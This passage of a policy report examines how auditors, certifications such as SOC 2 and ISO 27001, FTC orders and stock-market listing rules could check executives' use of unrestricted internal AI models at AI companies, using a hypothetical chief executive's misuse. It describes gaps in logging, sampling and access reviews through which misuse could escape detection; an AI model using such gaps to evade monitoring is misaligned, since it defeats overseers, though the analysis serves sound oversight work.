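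Cooper's team could search the ledger without asking Sullivan's staff for each entry, and she could go over his head to a director. If she had lacked either option, he might have stopped her. Even so, the false line-cost entries continued for five quarters before anyone inside the company successfully challenged them. WorldCom later said it was doubling its internal audit staff (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

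Sullivan needed the false entries to stay in the ledger because they produced the profit he wanted to report. The chief executive in the test case, like any executive who misuses a model, gains nothing from keeping the log and has good reason to want it deleted. Checking that the record is complete therefore matters even more for model use than for accounts.

### The rule on keeping business messages

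US securities firms must keep written communications about their business so that regulators can examine them later. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep messages relating to the firm's "business as such". They must keep these for three years, and investment advisers must keep theirs for five, according to SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's main trade association. Regulators call messages sent outside this system off-channel communications, and these are typically texts or WhatsApp messages on an employee's own phone.

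On 17 December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced the first case in a long campaign, a $125 million penalty against JPMorgan's broker-dealer (*JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, 2021). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, fined the bank another $75 million. JPMorgan admitted that between January 2018 and November 2020 its staff had discussed company business on personal devices and that it had kept none of those messages.

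Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines* reports that the staff who used unrecorded channels included "managing directors and other senior supervisors", who were responsible for enforcing the recordkeeping rule. Banking Dive reports that the practice was firm-wide and that nobody inside the bank hid it.

Regulators also fined many firms besides JPMorgan. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 firms a total of more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC fined 11 institutions more than $710 million. *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reproduces the SEC's count of 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the start of its 2022 fiscal year. Some actions covered two companies in the same group, so the number of firms is not exactly 95, and the $2.3 billion excludes the CFTC's fines.

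### Whether the duty bound senior people

These cases are the best available evidence on whether a duty to record constrains senior staff in practice, and they are discouraging. The rule covered senior staff as much as anyone else, but they broke it for years, in front of subordinates, at many of the industry's largest firms. A junior banker who objected would often have had to complain to someone in the same chat, and it took outside regulators to stop the practice.

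The cases do not show how many senior people followed the recordkeeping rules, or that those who broke them had something to hide. Many probably texted because it was quick and their clients did the same, but an investigator can't confirm that without the messages. Regulators also fined the firms, so shareholders bore much of the cost of their managers' texting.

Bank managers became seriously concerned about recording once the fines began, which suggests that a duty to record can influence senior people if a regulator enforces it. It is harder to know whether the effect lasts without enforcement.

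### What happened to the campaign after January 2025

The SEC announced its last batch of these cases in January 2025, against nine investment advisers and three broker-dealers (Nicholson, *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*). In April 2026, under new leadership, the agency said the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and called them "a misallocation of Commission resources" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group, called the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

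The SEC's criticism is partly fair, especially about the size of the fines. But a missing record usually does harm indirectly, by leaving investigators unable to prove some other case. The SEC's own officials said in 2021 that JPMorgan's failures had hindered several investigations.

The recordkeeping rules still apply. When one defendant contested an off-channel charge, the judge refused to dismiss it and wrote that "as of now, the rules say what they say" (Milbank, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). The SEC had planned to propose changes in October 2026, including one to clarify or remove the "business as such" test (ThinkAdvisor, *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?*, 2026). On 30 November, Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) reported that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose lighter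 duties for investment advisers.

The securities industry wants record-keeping rules to cover only formal, substantive messages to clients, according to Gibson Dunn. Such a rule may suit banks, but it would be a poor model for AI companies. It would not cover any of the chief executive's six weeks of sessions in the test case, which were informal and involved no client.

### What an auditor of executives' model use would test

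No standard yet tells auditors how to examine executives' own use of AI models, but most of the financial tests have a close equivalent.

| Financial audit | Executives' model use | Possible sign of override |
|---|---|---|
| Examine unusual journal entries | Examine use of privileged accounts | An executive with no research duties uses a model that does not refuse |
| Check that the list of entries is complete | Compare the log with the servers' own counts | The servers did more work than the log shows |
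| Compare past estimates with results | Compare the reason given for access with later use | Access for "safety testing" produces no tests |
| Find the purpose of unusual transactions | Review exceptions to logging and approval rules | The person who benefits approved the exception |

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, say internal auditors could examine access controls, logging and controls on override, among other things. They also warn that a company can have sound written procedures while its technical controls fail. An auditor therefore has to inspect the systems as well as the written policy.

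Here too, the auditor should start with privileged accounts, which can open an unrestricted model, grant access to someone else or edit the log. The auditor should ask for the list of these accounts on an unannounced date, because an executive could otherwise give up his access the week before each audit and take it back afterwards.

Executives' use of a model is harder to detect when it goes through other people. They can have an assistant type the questions or an engineer start an agent that runs overnight, and the log would then show the name of the assistant or the engineer. The auditor can look for accounts whose requests do not fit their owners' jobs, and interview assistants without their boss in the room. Companies could also require anyone who uses a model on another person's behalf to record that person's name, although an assistant acting for a determined chief executive might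 leave it out.

To find gaps in the log, the auditor can compare two counts of tokens, or text fragments:

missing use = tokens the servers processed − tokens in the log

Suppose every request in the test case uses 2,000 tokens. Over six weeks the 5,000 staff would use 15 billion tokens, and the chief executive, sending 50 requests each working day, would use 3 million. If the auditor accepted a mismatch of 0.1 percent between the log and the servers' counts across the whole company, up to 15 million tokens could be missing without being questioned, five times what he used. If the auditor counted only the unrestricted model, and 40 people used it at the same rate, his 3 million would be 2.5 percent of a 120 million total, and a gap that size would stand out. The comparison works only if the administrator who keeps the log cannot also change the servers' counts.

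Exemptions are often the easiest of these to check. For every exemption from logging or from a rule that two people must approve access, the auditor should find out who asked for it, who approved it, why, and when it ends. No executive should approve his own exemption. A request from the chief executive should go to the board committee. In the test case, this rule would have forced the chief executive either to explain himself to the directors or to ask the administrator to break a written rule.

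### Where the findings should go

An auditor who finds that an executive has misused a model should report it to the independent directors without asking that executive first. The PCAOB already tells financial auditors to report fraud involving senior managers directly to the audit committee, and the IAASB requires them to discuss with the directors what further work is needed when they suspect management of fraud. At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit continued because she took it to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee.

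The directors may do nothing, particularly if the chief executive controls who sits on the board. In a financial audit, US law can then require the auditor to tell the SEC about an illegal act that materially affects the accounts. An auditor of model use would have no such general duty and might be bound by a confidentiality agreement. A contract could let the auditor take findings that the directors ignore to a regulator or other outside body, but the company would have to agree to this beforehand.

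### Why financial auditors do not check this now

These companies' auditors know a great deal about management override, but they look for it only where it could distort the accounts. The PCAOB limits their interest in fraud to material misstatements, meaning those large enough to matter to people who rely on the financial statements. Even at $100 per million tokens, the chief executive's six weeks of use would cost the company $300, which no auditor would notice. His plans would become relevant to the auditors if the plans led to a large fine or lawsuit, but by then the officials would already have come under pressure.

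Many listed companies must have their controls audited, but the audit covers controls over financial reporting, so it does not solve the problem of executives who bypass the record. Gomez and colleagues found that the outside checks AI companies commission mostly concern particular model capabilities or security certificates, and largely leave out the risks of using models internally before release. No client asks financial auditors to read executives' prompts, and few auditors would know how to interpret an AI agent's log.

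### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Companies would object to the expense, as SIFMA does about keeping bankers' messages. But banks have to capture conversations on thousands of personal phones, while an AI company's own servers can log every session automatically. The main cost is paying people to read the logs, and there are few executives. At a minute per request, reading everything the chief executive sent in six weeks would take 25 hours. Reading the same amount for each of 15 executives would take 375 hours, or about one and a half full-time readers for six weeks. Auditors would need to read much less than that, since they would normally start with permissions and totals.

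The need to keep company strategy secret is a more serious objection. Executives may use a model to prepare a merger, plan a negotiation or think through legal advice, and a leak could be very expensive. Financial auditors already read board minutes and unpublished contracts, so companies know how to share secrets under strict terms. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access and letting them read sensitive material only in a controlled environment. Showing legal advice to an outside auditor can weaken the company's right to withhold it in court, so a lawyer working for the board committee could read those sessions instead.

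Executives may also have asked a company model about an illness or a divorce. The limits that keep auditors from browsing other employees' prompts should cover these questions too. The company can tell executives to keep personal questions out of its internal systems, and let a director settle disputes about private material.

However, executives who move their personal questions elsewhere might move company business too, as the bankers did when they sent unrecorded messages from their own phones. This is less dangerous at AI companies, because a public chatbot on a personal phone still refuses many harmful requests, and executives can normally reach an unreleased, unrestricted model only through the company's servers. If the auditor confirms that every route to that model is logged and that nobody has copied its weights, there is little reason to ask for an executive's phone.

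## SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the FTC's order against Uber: outside checks on staff access

Financial auditors have little reason to ask who opened an unrestricted model, but other outsiders already test staff access at most large software companies. Business customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both as evidence that it will protect their data. For either one, the supplier pays an independent firm to examine its security controls. A regulator can also force a company to accept outside checks, as the FTC did after Uber let its monitoring of its staff lapse.

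### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC 2 is an attestation, meaning that an outside examiner signs an opinion that a company's stated controls exist or work. The examiner must be an accounting firm, because the rules come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

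Two groups of SOC 2 security criteria matter most for staff. CC6 covers how a company restricts, adds and removes access and prevents unauthorised access, according to *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, a guide by the audit firm Linford & Co. CC7 covers system operations, including how the company detects and responds to unusual activity.

The criteria describe results and leave the company to choose its controls. One company might satisfy CC6 by requiring two approvals for every grant of access, and another by having managers review a list of users every quarter. The AICPA also publishes optional guidance called "points of focus". According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the revised points encourage companies to consider every type of access, including that of service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person.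 AI agents often run under such accounts.

A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. If a company adopts a rule on 1 June that managers must review access every quarter, a Type 1 report dated 30 June can confirm that the rule exists and makes sense, but only a Type 2 report can show that managers followed it.

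The company's management decides which system the examiner reviews. It writes a description of the system, including the software, people and procedures inside its boundary, and signs an assertion that the description is accurate. The AICPA's criteria can apply to a whole organisation or a single division. The examiner can object to a misleading description but cannot insist that the company add its research computers. A company could therefore receive a clean report on its public chatbot even though nobody examined its unrestricted internal model.

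The public does not normally see a SOC 2 report. The AICPA's rules restrict its use to the company and to readers who know enough to understand it, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Companies usually ask outsiders to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A Type 2 report lists the examiner's tests and any failures. A company may publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, which leaves those details out.

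### ISO 27001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body, normally accredited by a national authority, reads the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body returns for a shorter audit at least once a year.

Under ISO 27001, too, the company sets the scope. It then assesses its risks and compares the controls it has chosen with the 93 listed in the standard's Annex A. In a statement of applicability, it records which controls it needs, whether it has put them in place, and why it has left out any of the 93. The certificate describes the scope in a sentence or two, but an outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell which controls the company excluded.

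Four of the Annex A controls bear directly on the hypothetical test case.

| Control | What it asks of the company | What it could change in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| 5.18, access rights | Grant, review, change and remove access under its own policy | Somebody would have to record and later review the chief executive's access |
| 8.2, privileged access rights | Restrict and manage the most powerful permissions | The administrator could not hand out the unrestricted model at will |
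| 8.15, logging | Produce, store, protect and analyse logs | Somebody would have to read the log |
| 8.16, monitoring activities | Watch systems for anomalous behaviour and follow it up | An alert might reach the security team |

On paper, these controls would fix most of what went wrong. But a company can comply by logging when people sign in and which files they open, without keeping the text of anyone's prompts. A companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, advises that even privileged users should not be able to delete logs of their own activity. Read literally, that advice would stop the administrator from deleting logs of the administrator's own activity, but not logs of the chief executive's. ISO/IEC 27002 is also only guidance, so a company can be certified without following it exactly.

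### A quarterly access review

Suppose 40 people at the company in the test case can use the unrestricted model, and the company reviews the list every quarter. An engineer exports the names. Each person's manager marks the name "keep", "change" or "remove" and signs the form. An administrator withdraws the access that managers rejected, someone checks a fresh list to confirm that it is gone, and the company files the paperwork.

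Months later, an examiner preparing a Type 2 report asks for the files from perhaps two of the year's four reviews. The examiner checks that each review took place on time, that the list was complete, that nobody approved their own access, and that rejected access was actually removed. This is worthwhile because people who change jobs often keep permissions they no longer need. But none of these checks covers what the 40 people asked the model.

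The chief executive has no manager to review his access. The form would probably go to the head of security, who works for him and would have to decide whether to remove his access. If the head of security marked it "keep", the examiner would find a complete and properly signed review. A SOC 2 examiner could still ask why a chief executive needs a model that does not refuse, but the criteria do not specifically require that question.

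An examiner can also miss access that lasts only a few weeks. With a review every 13 weeks, six weeks of access has a 46 percent chance (6 ÷ 13) of overlapping with one. If the examiner inspects half of the reviews, the chance that the access appears in one of those falls to 23 percent.

### What a sample of 25 can find

Examiners work from samples because some controls operate thousands of times a year. For a control that people use many times a day, examiners commonly test a few dozen cases. By the same formula as for the internal auditors' sample of log entries, if 1 event in 1,000 is improper, the chance that a random sample of 25 includes at least one improper event is

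1 − 0.999^25 ≈ 2.5%

The probability rises slowly with the size of the sample.

| Events in the sample | Chance of including an improper one |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If 0.1 percent of events are improper, an examiner needs a sample of a little under 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since 0.999^*n* = 0.05 at that size. As a rule of thumb, the sample size for a 95 percent chance is about three divided by the share of improper events.

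A sample of 25 is reasonable for the examiner's purpose, which is to learn whether a control usually works. If managers skipped the approval step for one access request in ten, a sample of 25 would include at least one skipped approval 93 percent of the time. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. But it is very weak evidence against a single deliberate exception, such as misuse by a chief executive.

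Even an examiner whose sample included the improper event might not recognise it. When testing approvals, the examiner checks whether each grant of access has one, and a grant to the chief executive could have a valid approval from the head of security. To notice the problem, the examiner would have to judge the reason for the grant as well as check the signature.

An internal auditor could start from the list of 40 people with access to the unrestricted model, which would work much better. But a SOC 2 examiner can do this only if that model is inside the boundary of the system being examined.

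### What the AI developers' certificates cover

OpenAI has advertised SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification for its API (the interface that other firms' software calls) and for the business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic has advertised both for its commercial services. Google Cloud lists the products its reports and certificates cover, including services that run its Gemini models. xAI has told business customers that it complies with SOC 2 Type 2 and offers details under a confidentiality agreement.

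Customers can learn from these statements which products come with the assurance, but not whether the examination covers research computers, unreleased models and helpful-only versions. It probably leaves most of them out, since customers pay for the examination indirectly and mainly want to know whether the supplier's staff can read their data. If so, outsiders would test the controls against an engineer opening a customer's files, but might not test any controls on that engineer's use of an unreleased model.

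The division may be less clear in practice. If the internal model runs on the same servers as the public one and staff sign in through the same system, the controls on sign-ins would cover both. A separate research cluster with its own administrators could fall entirely outside those controls. Customers who have signed the agreement can check the system description to see which arrangement applies, and a developer could tell everyone else by publishing one paragraph of that description.

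Both standards allow a developer to widen the boundary to include internal use. This would cost little, because the company already pays the examiners, who know how to test permissions and logs. Listed companies need similar tests of the IT general controls on the systems behind their financial accounts. The boundary would matter even more if a developer counted its SOC 2 examiner as the outside auditor that the White House Accord requires. A developer might do so because the Accord, as Desai complained, does not define who is qualified.

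### Uber's promise to watch its staff

Customers can refuse to buy from a company without a SOC 2 report, but they cannot compel an examination of anything else. The FTC can order a broader examination if it first finds that a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them.

In November 2014 journalists reported that an Uber executive had suggested hiring researchers to look into the personal lives of reporters who criticised the company. Another article described "God View", an internal tool that displayed riders' personal information. Uber responded by publishing a strict policy, which said that employees "at every level" could look at riders' and drivers' data only for legitimate business purposes and that data security specialists would continuously monitor and audit access.

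The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Uber did not keep this promise. In December 2014 the company built an automated system to monitor access, but did not design or staff it to cover thousands of employees and temporary workers. It stopped using the system in about August 2015 and began to build another. From then until May 2016, it failed to follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored only access to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.

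Uber was therefore monitoring access to its executives' data when it should have been monitoring how all staff, including executives, used riders' data. The lapse shows why AI companies that replace their monitoring software should keep the old system running until the new one works.

Until about September 2014, all of Uber's programs and engineers could reach a store of sensitive data through one shared key with full administrative rights, so a log could not have shown which engineer had used the key.

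The FTC charged Uber with deceiving consumers by saying that it monitored its staff when it often did not, rather than with the failure to monitor them. A company that had promised nothing would have been harder to charge on this point, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend saying less.

When the FTC (2017) announced a settlement with Uber in August 2017, it did not know that the company had suffered a second large data breach during the investigation. Intruders had taken files that included about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Uber learned of this in November 2016, paid the intruders $100,000, and told the FTC a year later. The FTC then negotiated stricter terms, which it finalized in October 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer at the time of the breach, of obstructing the FTC's investigation. The FTC had the legal power to demand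 answers throughout, but it did not know to ask about the breach.

### What the FTC ordered Uber to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts at least 20 years. It forbids Uber from misrepresenting how closely it monitors or audits staff access to personal information. It also requires a written privacy programme covering risks from inside and outside the company. An independent assessor must examine the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years. The assessor needs at least three years' experience in privacy, and an FTC official can reject any candidate.

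Uber must send each assessment to the FTC within ten days of its completion and keep the supporting material for five years. Unlike an ordinary SOC 2 examination, these assessments are backed by the FTC's legal powers. The FTC can also demand other records and reports on ten days' notice, and interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk. It said at the time of the first settlement that each violation of a final order could cost up to $40,654.

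However, the order does not expressly require Uber to log or review staff access to riders' data, although the first charge concerned a lapse in that monitoring. EPIC, a privacy group, asked the FTC to require an automated system for reporting improper access by employees. The FTC (2018) replied that the order addressed Uber's deceptive statements and was not meant to impose specific obligations that might be unrelated to them. It argued that the general duty to control foreseeable risks covered many of EPIC's concerns, and that Uber could face large penalties for unreasonable procedures. The assessor therefore has to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

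Two other commenters objected to the word "assessment". The World Privacy Forum argued that an auditor measures a company against criteria set in advance, while an assessor uses a standard set by the company. The FTC answered that the assessor must explain why Uber's controls suit its size and the sensitivity of its data, and must certify that the controls work. But the order requires each assessment to include that certification, and does not tell the assessor to list weaknesses.

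### Ring and the stricter orders

The FTC tightened the standard terms of its data security orders in 2019. In a post that year, an FTC official attributed the change to a hearing on how to improve the orders and a 2018 appeals court ruling that struck down its order against LabMD, a laboratory company, as too vague to enforce. The new orders named specific safeguards, required assessors to show their evidence, and made senior officers certify compliance every year. They also gave the FTC the power to approve or reject the assessor again every two years.

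The FTC applied its newer approach to staff access in its 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home security camera company. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could watch every customer's videos. Over about three months in 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom".

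Ring caught the employee because a colleague reported him, not through software. Her supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The FTC said Ring learned of this and several later incidents only because people reported them, and had no idea how many others there had been. Ring's record is worse than that of the NSA, whose audits caught some of the misuse by its own staff.

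The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023) required Ring to pay $5.8 million and accept much more detailed duties than Uber had.

| | Uber, 2018 | Ring, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of staff access | No express requirement | Ring must log and monitor each time staff access a recording |
| Review of who needs access | No express requirement | At least once a year |
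| Assessor's evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | Specific evidence, with no finding resting mainly on management's word |
| Weaknesses | No instruction to list them | Assessor must identify them and follow up earlier ones |
| Chief executive | No yearly certificate | Must certify compliance every year |
| Sending assessments to the FTC | Every one | The first, and later ones on request |

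The assessor must also state how many hours each team member worked and cannot withhold documents from the FTC by claiming that they are confidential. The Ring order is weaker than Uber's in the last row, though, because the FTC has to request an assessment that might reveal problems.

If terms like Ring's applied to internal AI use, they would come closer to catching the test case than any SOC 2 report would. The logging duty has no exception for executives. If it covered sessions with an unrestricted model, the assessor could compare the log with the list of people who needed the model for their work. The chief executive would also have to certify each year that he knew of no undisclosed breach, so hiding his own misuse would mean lying to a federal agency, which is a crime. He could still misuse the model a good deal before a review, because a yearly access review has only about a 12 percent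 chance of falling within a given six weeks.

Ring's order also came nearly six years after the employee's spying. The FTC acts on past conduct, one company at a time. Ring's log covers videos of customers, but an AI company executive might compile files on public officials without touching any customer's data.

### Whether compelled assessments have worked

Such assessments did badly in their best-known test, at Facebook. The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to get an outside assessment every two years, and the company hired the accounting firm PwC. PwC's 2017 report later became public in redacted form. In it, PwC (2018) said that it had tested the controls over the two years to February 2017 through inquiry, observation and inspection, and concluded that they were working with "sufficient effectiveness". As EPIC (2018) pointed out, PwC reached that conclusion after Cambridge Analytica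 had harvested the data of 87 million users.

MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that in 2013 PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked whether device makers handled its data as they had promised. Facebook then changed the standard for the next two assessments, according to its letter to Senator Ron Wyden. Assessments are a weaker check when the company can change the standard after a poor result.

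In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, treats these reviews as attestations that rely on the company's own assertions. According to an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she complains that the process can be circular because the assessor starts from the company's claim that its privacy programme is reasonable. SOC 2 is less prone to this because the AICPA writes the criteria, but management still supplies the description of the company's system and chooses the controls.

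The company also chooses and pays the assessor. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to protect privacy "on the cheap". The FTC's own staff could inspect companies instead, but that would cost the public more and require expertise the agency might struggle to hire.

Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who represented Google when the FTC investigated it in 2011, defended the system to Axios (2019). He said that internal assessments work well because people can lose their jobs or go to jail when they fail, and that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. His point about audits is strong for a company of Google's size but weaker for unrestricted AI models, since a company should have few of them and give few people access. As for his point about personal consequences, PwC's favourable reports on Facebook did not stop the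 scandal, and the FTC later imposed its $5 billion penalty on the company.

PwC eventually reached a harsher view. In an assessment it could not complete, it told Facebook that it would have found the controls not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the Cambridge Analytica story was public and the FTC was investigating. Assessors may look harder when a regulator is watching, or PwC may have had new facts.

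Outsiders have less evidence for judging the orders written since 2018, because the FTC does not routinely publish the assessments. Anyone can request them under freedom of information law, but the agency must remove trade secrets and other confidential material. Chopra (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, supported the Uber order but argued that the FTC should publish the assessments with redactions. EPIC obtained the 2017 Facebook report only by requesting it in March 2018, the month the scandal became front-page news.

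## Anthropic's stock-market listing and the control rules that follow from it

The FTC can force a company to accept outside checks only after bringing a case against it. Securities law binds every company whose shares trade on an American exchange, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Anthropic became such a company on 19 November 2026. Its executives now have to certify its reports, its directors have to receive certain complaints from staff, and its auditor will have to test some of its computer systems. But Congress wrote most of these rules to protect investors from false accounts, so they apply to records of model use only in some cases.

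### Which developers are listed

| Developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private |

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion and made the sale the largest initial public offering on record. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June, but that by the end of September Sam Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. A confidential filing does not by itself impose any of the duties of a listed company.

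### What listing adds

Most of the duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood that they know of, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any fraud involving managers, however small. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

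Section 404 of the act covers internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these checks every year and publish its conclusion, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on them. Neither management nor the auditor can call the controls effective if there is even one "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts will go uncaught.

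A listed company also needs an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor and can engage its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense. It must have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, including anonymous ones from employees. The procedure need not cover a complaint that the chief executive was using a model to plan how to pressure officials, though a committee may choose to accept complaints on any subject.

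The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta trade, does not. Anthropic's promise under the White House Accord to set up an internal team therefore goes beyond what Nasdaq requires.

Since 2023 the SEC has also required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's systems or the information on them. An engineer who copied and sold a model's weights could easily cause one, but a chief executive who asked an administrator for access and was given it probably would not, since the access was authorised and damaged nothing. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risk and how the board oversees it, but they can do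 this in general terms.

### The dates for Anthropic

The SEC gives a newly listed company until its second annual report to include management's assessment and the auditor's opinion of its internal controls over financial reporting. Companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion can delay the auditor's opinion for up to five years. Anthropic does not qualify for this delay because its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025.

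Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, lists the company as a "non-accelerated filer", a category normally exempt from the auditor's opinion on internal controls. The classification has limited significance because a newly listed company of any size stays in that category until it has been reporting for a year and has filed one annual report. Anthropic will have done both by the end of 2027, and its publicly held shares will almost certainly be worth far more than the $700 million that puts a company in the top category.

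| Date | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|
| From listing | Disclose material cyber incidents; have an audit committee with a complaints procedure and at least one independent member |
| Mid-February 2027 | Have a majority of independent members on the committee |
| 31 March 2027 | File its first annual report, with certifications but without the section 404 assessment or opinion |
| 17 May 2027 | File its first quarterly report |
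| November 2027 | Have only independent members on the committee |
| 29 February 2028 | File its second annual report, with management's assessment and the auditor's opinion on controls as of 31 December 2027 |

Anthropic's first quarterly report comes so late because the company put its third-quarter results into the prospectus. It added them on 2 November, and its June figures would have become too old to use on 13 November, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

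The public will therefore wait more than fifteen months after the listing for an auditor's opinion on Anthropic's controls. SpaceX should be on the same timetable, because its first annual report as a listed company will also cover 2026. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has said he wants to reduce the burden on newly listed companies, so the later dates could change. Anthropic could also act early. In late 2025, when it was still private, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in NDTV Profit's *Claude-Maker Anthropic Hires Lawyers For Potential IPO, Races Rival OpenAI To Market* said companies of its size commonly operate as if they were already publicly traded.

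### IT general controls and where they stop

Auditors cannot check a large company's accounts by hand, because software produces most of the figures. For example, an AI developer that bills many customers by the token uses a program to multiply each customer's tokens by a price. An auditor can test that program on a few bills in March and find that it works. To rely on it for the rest of the year, the auditor needs to know that nobody changed it later without approval, that only authorized people can edit the prices, and that the computers ran the job every night. The controls over program changes, access to systems and the running of the computers are called IT general controls.

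Auditors test IT general controls on a system to check whether they can trust the figures it produces, so they begin with the accounts and work backwards to the software. Their tests cover systems such as billing, payroll and the general ledger, but not a system that feeds no significant figure, however dangerous it might be in other ways.

At an AI company, the control rules treat records of customer and staff usage differently, though the two may look almost identical. Customer usage produces revenue, which at Anthropic came to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the auditor has to consider whether the record of it is complete and who can alter it. Staff usage is not billed, and its cost may be far too small to matter to an audit. For a company without steady profits, auditors often treat errors below about half a percent of revenue as immaterial, which for those nine months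 would be $166 million, while the tokens the chief executive uses in the hypothetical test case might cost $300.

Staff use may still enter the accounts as a total. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing to train and run its models, and a developer has to divide such costs between research and serving customers. An auditor checking that division might want counts of internal work recorded by the servers. Those counts would also help anyone looking for gaps in the log of staff sessions. But the auditor needs only company or department totals, and would have no reason to match them to people or to read a prompt.

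### SEC v. SolarWinds

The SEC once tried to apply the law on accounting controls to computer security in general. A 1977 statute requires listed companies to keep "internal accounting controls" that ensure, among other things, that people can access company assets only with management's authorisation. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company whose products Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC argued that the company's source code and products were assets, and that weak passwords and other lapses had left them open to unauthorised access.

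If the courts had agreed, the SEC could have similarly argued that a company breaks securities law when it lets staff access a helpful-only model, which is a valuable asset, without permission.

Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the argument on 18 July 2024. He read "accounting" to mean financial accounting, so the controls in question are those that keep transactions and books accurate. He said the SEC's reading would let it regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds and the background checks on its night guards. He also dismissed a claim about the company's procedures for reporting incidents to the people who write its disclosures, because mistakes in two cases did not show that the procedures were badly designed.

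He did let the SEC pursue one fraud claim, which, like the charge against Uber, concerned what SolarWinds had said about its controls. A statement on the company's website described strong controls on passwords and access, but according to the SEC, its staff knew that many employees had administrative rights they did not need.

The SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025, on terms that prevent it from bringing the same claims again, but said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. No appeals court has therefore reviewed Engelmayer's reading, and another judge could disagree with it. A month before his ruling, the printing company R.R. Donnelley had paid about $2.1 million to settle a case based on the broader reading, with two SEC commissioners dissenting. After the withdrawal, though, the SEC seems unlikely to use the broader reading against an AI developer soon.

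The broader reading would not have helped much with the test case, because the statute depends on whether management authorised the access, and the chief executive is part of management. The broader reading would have covered an engineer who opened the unrestricted model without permission.

### What listing changes for usage records

No rule that came with the listing requires Anthropic to log what its staff ask its models, keep the text, have anyone read it, or include executives in such checks. Facebook's experience suggests that a company can pass audits of its financial controls and still fail to control how its data is used. Its auditor approved its financial controls year after year while Cambridge Analytica's data harvesting took place and came to light.

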